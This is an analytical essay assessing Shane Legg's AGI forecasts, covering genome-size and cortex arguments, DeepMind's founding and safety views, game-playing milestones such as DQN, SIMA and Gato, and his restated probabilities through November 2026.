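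This result applies only to predictors that succeed on every sequence up to the limit. People don't succeed on all of them, so the result doesn't rule out a simple algorithm for intelligence. Legg also proved that simple predictors can learn some sequences far more complex than themselves, and that any sequence that only a complex predictor can learn takes an astronomically long time to compute. A short program could therefore still learn the patterns people encounter.

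The argument also covers only what a newborn brings to learning. If the senses deliver a million bits a second for 16 hours a day, they deliver about 4 × 10^14 bits over 20 years, nearly 70,000 times the size of the raw genome. Much of this input is repetitive, but most of what an adult knows could still come from it. An AGI designer would not need to build that knowledge in, because a machine can also learn it if given suitable experience.

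Transformer language models have the same division. The code that defines and trains a basic one fits in a few hundred lines, while the trained network can contain hundreds of billions of learned numbers. Nielsen favoured the idea of a simple algorithm, mainly because he thought optimism made for better research, but he doubted that anyone would ever find an AI program of a thousand lines or fewer. His doubt seems less justified now, although the systems that companies run need far more code and a great deal of carefully chosen data.

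### How many specialized parts could the genome encode?

The opposing view is that intelligence comes from many different mechanisms. Nielsen quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who wrote that "the power of intelligence stems from our vast diversity" and pointed to the brain's hundreds of regions with different architectures. *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* argues similarly from textbook neuroscience and conjectures that each region probably has its own small-scale wiring.

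The genome does limit this diversity. If evolution had to specify a million separate modules within Kurzweil's 23 million bytes, each would get 23 bytes, about a few words of text. That rules out millions of elaborate, independently designed modules. With the raw figure of 775 megabytes, each module would get 775 bytes, enough for a very short program, so the conclusion depends on how much of the genome matters.

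But Minsky needed only hundreds of regions. Even Kurzweil's low figure of 23 million bytes, divided among 500 regions, gives each one 46,000 bytes, or about 7,500 English words, which is compatible with Minsky's picture. Kurzweil himself expected engineers to draw on hundreds of brain regions, "each with different methods". The small genome counts against a brain with an enormous number of hand-built parts, but it is compatible with anything from one general learning rule to several hundred specialized ones.

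Animals also show that a short genome can encode a lot of inborn skill. On the same mailing list two months before Legg's exchange, Mahoney (2007) put the upper limit on the brain's inborn assumptions at about 6 × 10^9 bits and thought even that was probably too high by a few orders of magnitude. Yet he warned that AGI might be harder than people thought. Bees are born knowing how to fly, build hives and gather food, and a bee's genome is less than a tenth as long as a human's. Campbell and colleagues (2025) found evidence in mice of a hardwired circuit for temporal difference learning. The rule takes one line of algebra, so a genome could plausibly encode it, and it makes later learning much more effective.

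### The uniform cortex

Legg's thesis contains better evidence for a simple learning mechanism than the size of the genome. The neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex, has nearly the same six-layered structure throughout, even though its regions do very different jobs. This suggests that the regions all process information by the same mechanism and differ mainly because they receive different inputs. Legg noted that in people blind from birth, unused visual areas take on other work, such as helping to process touch during braille reading.

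He also cited an experiment on ferrets, which Nielsen describes in more detail. Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex. Groups of neurons that respond to particular orientations developed there, forming a messier version of the map in the normal visual cortex. The ferrets also learned to respond differently to different lights. The researchers tested only crude aspects of vision, though, so the result doesn't show that auditory cortex can do everything visual cortex does.

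This evidence is more relevant to AGI because it concerns the cortex, which performs most of the functions an AGI would need. A small genome could still produce a cortex that uses dozens of unrelated mechanisms. But if one mechanism serves sight, hearing and language, an engineer who finds it or an equivalent has solved a large part of the problem at once. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* develops this view and contrasts it with the theory that evolution built the mind from specialized modules.

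People also learn things like calculus and computer programming, for which evolution can't have prepared special machinery. The mechanism that learns these must depend on very general assumptions, for example that patterns recur and that large things consist of smaller ones. This is a reason to expect the mechanism to be general even if its description turns out to be long.

The case for a uniform cortex has limits too. Areas whose six layers look alike under a microscope may still differ in their fine wiring. The cortex also works with the rest of the brain, which Mahoney observed has a complex and poorly understood structure. Legg's wiring examples from 2007 are relevant here. The experiments that rerouted signals in ferrets suggest that cortex can learn from whatever signals reach it, but in a normal animal genes largely determine which signals reach which area. Legg could consistently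 believe both that the cortex uses one general method and that the inborn connections around it are too important to leave out.

### Why the bound gives no date

Even if the argument succeeds and some program of 23 million bytes learns as well as a person, researchers would still have to find it, and short programs can be very hard to find. There are 2^1000, or about 10^301, strings of just 1,000 bits, far too many for any computer to try. Researchers don't search at random, but no one can tell from the program's length how soon they will find it.

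Legg proved in his thesis that no consistent formal system can prove that any particular algorithm has predictive power beyond a certain level, which he put at around 1,000 bits of complexity. He concluded that work on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental. He thought artificial evolution, one such experiment, could go much faster than natural evolution because researchers could select directly for intelligence and start from a rough model of the neocortex. He did not estimate how much computing it would take.

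A forecaster can't get a date from the genome's size without knowing how fast researchers make discoveries. If they had to discover 184 million bits of design and found ten million a year, they would need about 18 years. At one million a year, they would need 184. Nobody has measured such a rate, and one good idea might replace millions of bits of detail or be useless without another. The genome was also just as small in 1950 as in 2009, so its size alone is no reason to expect AGI in 2025 rather than in 1975 or 2125.

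Kurzweil didn't get his dates from the genome either. In *One Half an Argument*, he expected $1,000 of hardware to match the brain by 2020. He allowed until around 2030 for the software because engineers would first have to work out the brain's methods.

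## How did these views enter DeepMind, and how have the forecasts fared?

Legg published his main forecast in December 2009. That year, at University College London, he had met Demis Hassabis, a former video game designer who had just finished a doctorate in neuroscience. TBPN Digest (2026), in its account of an interview with Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby, places the meeting at a lecture on AI safety. In 2010, they and Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis's family who had worked in social policy, founded DeepMind to build AGI.

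Hassabis already believed in AGI and in using the brain as a guide to it, as he explained in The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010). He had turned from game AI to AGI in 2005 and chosen neuroscience because he thought it "would be crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint". He wanted to find the brain's algorithms, such as the one that turns an image into an abstract idea like a city, and then write them in whatever form suited silicon. He didn't want to copy the brain's wiring, a method he thought was at least 50 years from producing AGI. So DeepMind would probably have started with a neuroscientific approach even without Legg.

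Legg brought DeepMind a formal theory of intelligence, a published date for AGI, a serious worry about the risks, and contacts. In the June 2011 LessWrong interview, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". Asked how likely human extinction was soon after human-level AI, he answered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. *Book Review*, an essay on Mallaby's biography, describes him as Hassabis's link to Kurzweil, Hutter and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI.

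Yudkowsky's institute organized the Singularity Summit, where Hassabis spoke on approaches to AGI in August 2010. According to 1843's *DeepMind and Google*, one of his slides was the first public mention of the company. Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the investor who funded the conference.

Hassabis still follows a timeline that DeepMind's founders set in 2010, and it fits Legg's dates. It is harder to say whether the timeline came from Legg, because Hassabis had been planning for AGI since 2005 and may not have needed much persuading.

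### Funding safe AGI

In a 2009 blog post, "Funding safe AGI", Legg criticized Yudkowsky's institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He understood its position to be that AGI was so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct design, had any hope of being safe. He thought that betting on one heavily constrained project meant "almost certain failure".

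He proposed a parent organization that would act like a venture capital firm. It would back several promising teams and replace those that made no progress with teams that had new ideas. Other people would develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team made serious progress, the main effort would go into making its design as safe as possible.

In 2011 Legg argued for leaving the main safety work until later. Nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so he thought purely abstract safety analysis would be "very shaky". One reader objected that researchers could study a class of designs, verify that it was safe, and only then explore within it. That would work if they could pick the right class in advance, but in 2011 they couldn't have picked transformers, which didn't exist until 2017.

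DeepMind became a research laboratory rather than an investor, but it still worked on a wide range of projects. Legg told Patel in 2023 that it had hundreds of PhDs working on them, and that some, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold, were unlikely to lead to AGI. Legg also led its safety research. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders obtained two conditions: no weapons applications, and an independent committee to oversee the deployment of AGI. According to TBPN Digest, Mallaby acknowledges that Hassabis has not fully kept to the military condition.

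The last step of the 2009 plan has proved the hardest, because a parent organization can tell its leading team to concentrate on safety but has no such authority over its competitors. OpenAI released its chatbot first and forced Google to respond. Hassabis told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI but failing as its steward. Legg had warned in the 2011 interview of "some kind of arms race" if large companies or governments began to panic in secret.

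By September 2026 several teams had made serious progress. According to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, Legg told the Financial Times that capabilities must not outrun safety controls. He also said it was "worth considering" a call by Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, to slow the release of frontier models. This is close to what Legg recommended in 2009, but it now depends on agreement between rivals.

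### The games milestone

The LessWrong interviewer also asked Legg what milestone would mean that human-level machine intelligence was at most five years away. Legg found the question difficult, but said "we'll be getting close" when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from a stream of perceptual input and transfer its understanding from one game to another.

Games suited both founders because Legg's thesis had defined intelligence as success across many environments, and Hassabis had spent years designing games. In a talk published by Stanford GSB (2026), Hassabis called games "the perfect proving ground" for algorithms. So the founders began with old Atari games, although they wanted to match human cognitive ability (Fast Company Middle East).

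Mnih and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network on nothing but the screen image and the score. On seven games it beat earlier programs at six and a human expert at three. The method, called a deep Q-network or DQN, uses Q-learning, one of the algorithms that Legg had listed in 2009 as candidates for what the brain does. The network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and training reduces the error

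δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. This is the temporal difference error again, with action values instead of state values.

Two years later a larger DeepMind team, which included Legg and Hassabis, published results for 49 games in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). They compared DQN with a professional games tester and with random play:

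score = 100 × (DQN − random) / (tester − random).

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, random play scored 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. On a scale where random play is 0% and the tester is 100%, DQN scored 1,327%. It scored above 75% on 29 of the 49 games. But it scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. An agent that never reaches a reward has no error to learn from.

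DeepMind's Agent57 (2020) beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set, including Montezuma's Revenge, partly by rewarding itself for reaching unfamiliar situations. This resembles the brain's internal reward for informative cues, which Legg had noted in 2009. But DQN and Agent57 both needed a separately trained network for each game, so they started each one from nothing, whereas a person who has played one game with ladders and keys has an advantage in the next.

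The first good evidence of transfer between complex games came in 2024 with SIMA, a DeepMind agent that watches the screen, follows written instructions and works the keyboard and mouse. DeepMind trained versions of SIMA, each on all but one of a set of commercial games. Each version was then tested on the game left out of its training, and on average these versions did nearly as well as agents trained only on that game. The skills were basic, such as turning, climbing a ladder or opening a map, and SIMA learned them by imitating people.

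Legg's condition required transfer, so 2024 is a fairer date for meeting it than 2015, the year of the Atari results. Human-level AI would then be due by 2029, five years later. If the Atari results had met the condition, it would have been due by 2020, and the milestone would have failed. The milestone may still have been the wrong thing to watch, because the biggest advances towards general ability came from networks that learned from text. Someone who followed only game-playing agents would have missed those advances.

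### Proto-AGI and Gato

In December 2011, Legg predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" by the end of 2019. The system that best matches his description is Gato, which DeepMind announced in May 2022. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed and colleagues (2022) trained one transformer with about 1.2 billion learned numbers on 604 tasks. They converted all the data, including words, patches of images, button presses and the movements of robot joints, into one kind of sequence. The network learned to predict the next item, and when that item was an action, it carried the action out. It got at least halfway to an expert's score on more than 450 of the tasks.

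| Legg's condition (2011) | Gato (2022) | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic vision | Captioned images and played Atari games from the screen | Yes |
| Basic sound processing | Had no training on sound | No |
| Basic movement control | Moved simulated bodies and stacked blocks with a real robot arm | Yes |
| Basic language | Held simple conversations, often superficial or factually wrong | Barely |
| Abilities learnt, not preprogrammed | Learned all of them, largely by copying expert programs and people | Yes |
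| Simple problems, including novel ones | Stacked unfamiliar shapes in about half of attempts, but usually needed extra training for a new task | Partly |

Legg was right about the kind of machine that was coming but somewhat early about when. Gato arrived almost two and a half years later than he predicted, and it could not process sound. Researchers had built separate systems with each of these abilities by 2019, and a determined team might have combined them sooner, but Legg predicted that he would see such a system, not just that someone could have built one.

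Gato also provided little evidence of the transfer that Legg had asked for in games. When the researchers left the Atari game Boxing out of Gato's training and then taught Gato to play it, the earlier training on other tasks didn't help.

### The restatements since 2023

In the 2023 interview with Patel, Legg gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. He credited Kurzweil's forecasts that computing power and data would both grow exponentially. That growth would make algorithms that could use them more valuable, so people would put more effort into finding such algorithms. This argument describes how language models came about better than his 2009 case, which relied on computing power and neuroscience and gave data no special role.

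Legg connected language models to his thesis. AIXI is an ideal sequence predictor with search and a reward signal added to make it an agent. Language models are very good sequence predictors, so in his view much of the problem was already solved. He thought they still needed search to be truly creative, because a system that imitates its data can only blend what the data already contains.

Legg still used the brain to identify what else the models lacked. He likened a model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time, to working memory, and its learned weights to the cortex, which changes slowly. People also have a hippocampus, which lets them hear a name once and remember it the next day, and the models had nothing like it. Legg expected a change of architecture to solve this and saw no "big walls".

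Legg next restated his forecast on 11 December 2025, when the mathematician Hannah Fry interviewed him for Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). He gave even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He repeated the 50% estimate to the Financial Times in September 2026, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). Then on 25 November he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

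News reports tend to describe Legg as holding firm. But a forecaster who gives the same odds for the same deadline, year after year, is becoming more optimistic, because less and less time remains. The log-normal curve fitted to his 2009 figures shows by how much. If F(t) is the probability that the curve gives to AGI arriving by date t, then the chance that it arrives between now and a deadline, given that it hasn't arrived yet, is

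[F(deadline) − F(now)] / [1 − F(now)].

"By 2028" could mean the start or the end of the year, so the table gives both.

| Date of statement | Legg's probability | 2009 curve, by start of 2028 | 2009 curve, by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 50% | 40% | 49% |
| December 2025 | 50% | 24% | 35% |
| September 2026 | 50% | 16% | 28% |
| November 2026 | 65% | 14% | 26% |

In 2023 Legg was roughly repeating his 2009 forecast. By November 2026 he put the chance of AGI before 2028 at more than four times what the old curve would have implied. He had good reason to update, since AI had improved very fast in those three years, but his recent figures are new judgements rather than a continuation of the 2009 forecast.

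### Is minimal AGI the same target?

The comparison also assumes that Legg was forecasting the same thing throughout. In 2009 he left "roughly human level AGI" undefined. The Decoder reports that he later defined minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including exceptional achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. His test is a stricter version of the one from 2023, in which teams with full access to the system must search for weak points for months and find none.

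The 2009 phrase is more naturally read as minimal AGI. "Roughly human level" suggests an ordinary person rather than Einstein, and in 2023 Legg still defined AGI by what people can "typically" do. On this reading, his central date has hardly changed since 1999.

If he meant full AGI, his forecast has moved later. In December 2025 he expected minimal AGI in about two years, which would put full AGI between about the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. The 2009 curve gave a 73% chance that full AGI would arrive by about the end of 2030.

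His colleagues use the more demanding definition. Constantin reports that the launch essay of the DeepMind Institute, which Legg directs with Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. In 2026, Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon'* that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, by which he meant human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. So Hassabis now seems to expect something like full AGI sooner than Legg's December 2025 timetable allowed.

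AI systems have reached some exceptional achievements before ordinary competence, the reverse of the order both definitions assume. In ten days of November 2026, they helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, and solved many smaller conjectures, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Yet the DeepMind Institute's essay, published two months earlier, says that current systems still fail at some basic tasks. In 2011, Legg had already called "human level" a vague term because a machine would be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others.

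### Is Legg an independent witness?

Legg helped build the technology he made predictions about. DeepMind produced the Atari agents and Gato, so he and his colleagues were partly responsible for whether and when his milestones were met. He also has a professional and probably a financial interest in people believing that AGI is near, and he helps decide what counts as AGI.

Legg's early forecasts are less open to suspicion because he made them before DeepMind existed, when predicting AGI was more likely to harm a researcher's reputation than help it. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports that Ben Goertzel, another early advocate of AGI, remembers that someone who talked about building thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase". A forecaster who works to bring about his own prediction can still be right. DeepMind was also only one of several AI companies, and OpenAI released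 the chatbot that set off the commercial race.

Insiders have recently been better forecasters than their critics expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. The general public and forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics underestimated AI the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months took between six and 18. Todd had himself argued in 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he is not a neutral judge either, though he marked down his own forecasts for being too slow. His results are a reason not to dismiss Legg for his position at Google, but they concern short-term predictions about particular abilities, and nobody has a comparable record for predicting AGI.

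Legg's response to OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 also counts in his favour. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that "we are now in the AGI era", and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, agreed that AGI had arrived. Legg could have claimed success for a forecast he had held since 1999. Instead, 凤凰网 reports, he said it was too early and that in his view Astra did not even meet OpenAI's own definition, which requires a system to do most economically valuable cognitive work. As a competitor, he had a reason to play down Astra, but he had also predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny AGI when it came, and he was now taking the sceptics' position himself.

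### Were the forecasts accurate?

By the standard Legg applies today, AGI had not arrived by early December 2026. The year he considered most likely, 2025, has passed, and the implied median is passing now. This doesn't refute the forecast, because the 2009 curve gave about a 50% chance that AGI would not have arrived by now, so neither outcome would have been surprising.

The case for calling the forecast accurate rests on how close AI has come to human level. In 2009 many informed people expected human-level AI late in the century, if at all. Legg's forecast, centred on the late 2020s, was a better guide to when systems of roughly today's power would appear. Some researchers would go further and say that AGI has already arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that it came with language models, because a system that masters language can attempt an open-ended set of tasks. He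 and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had already argued in 2023 that AGI was here. Legg would be right on that view too, since his 90% range began in 2018, although AGI would have arrived a few years before his most likely date.

The same flexibility is also an argument against the forecast. Legg's range of 2018 to 2036 covers almost every date that anyone now proposes for AGI, and he gave no definition in 2009 that would let a critic prove him wrong. The systems also have gaps. In the Google DeepMind interview of December 2025, Legg himself said they were weak at visual understanding and at continual learning, which means continuing to learn after training. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. Goertzel found that Astra was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and he thought it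 lacked a creative spark. His complaint about creativity is hard to reconcile with the mathematical work of that November, although VentureBeat notes that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

The gap in continual learning matters most, because minimal AGI has to do what most people can, and most people learn on the job. Legg also identified this gap in 2023, when he compared language models with the hippocampus. Because the gap remains, his forecast has not yet come true, though it was far better than most of its rivals.

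If minimal AGI does not exist by the start of 2028, the 65% probability Legg gave in November 2026 will look overconfident, but his 2009 forecast still puts about 43% of its probability on later dates.
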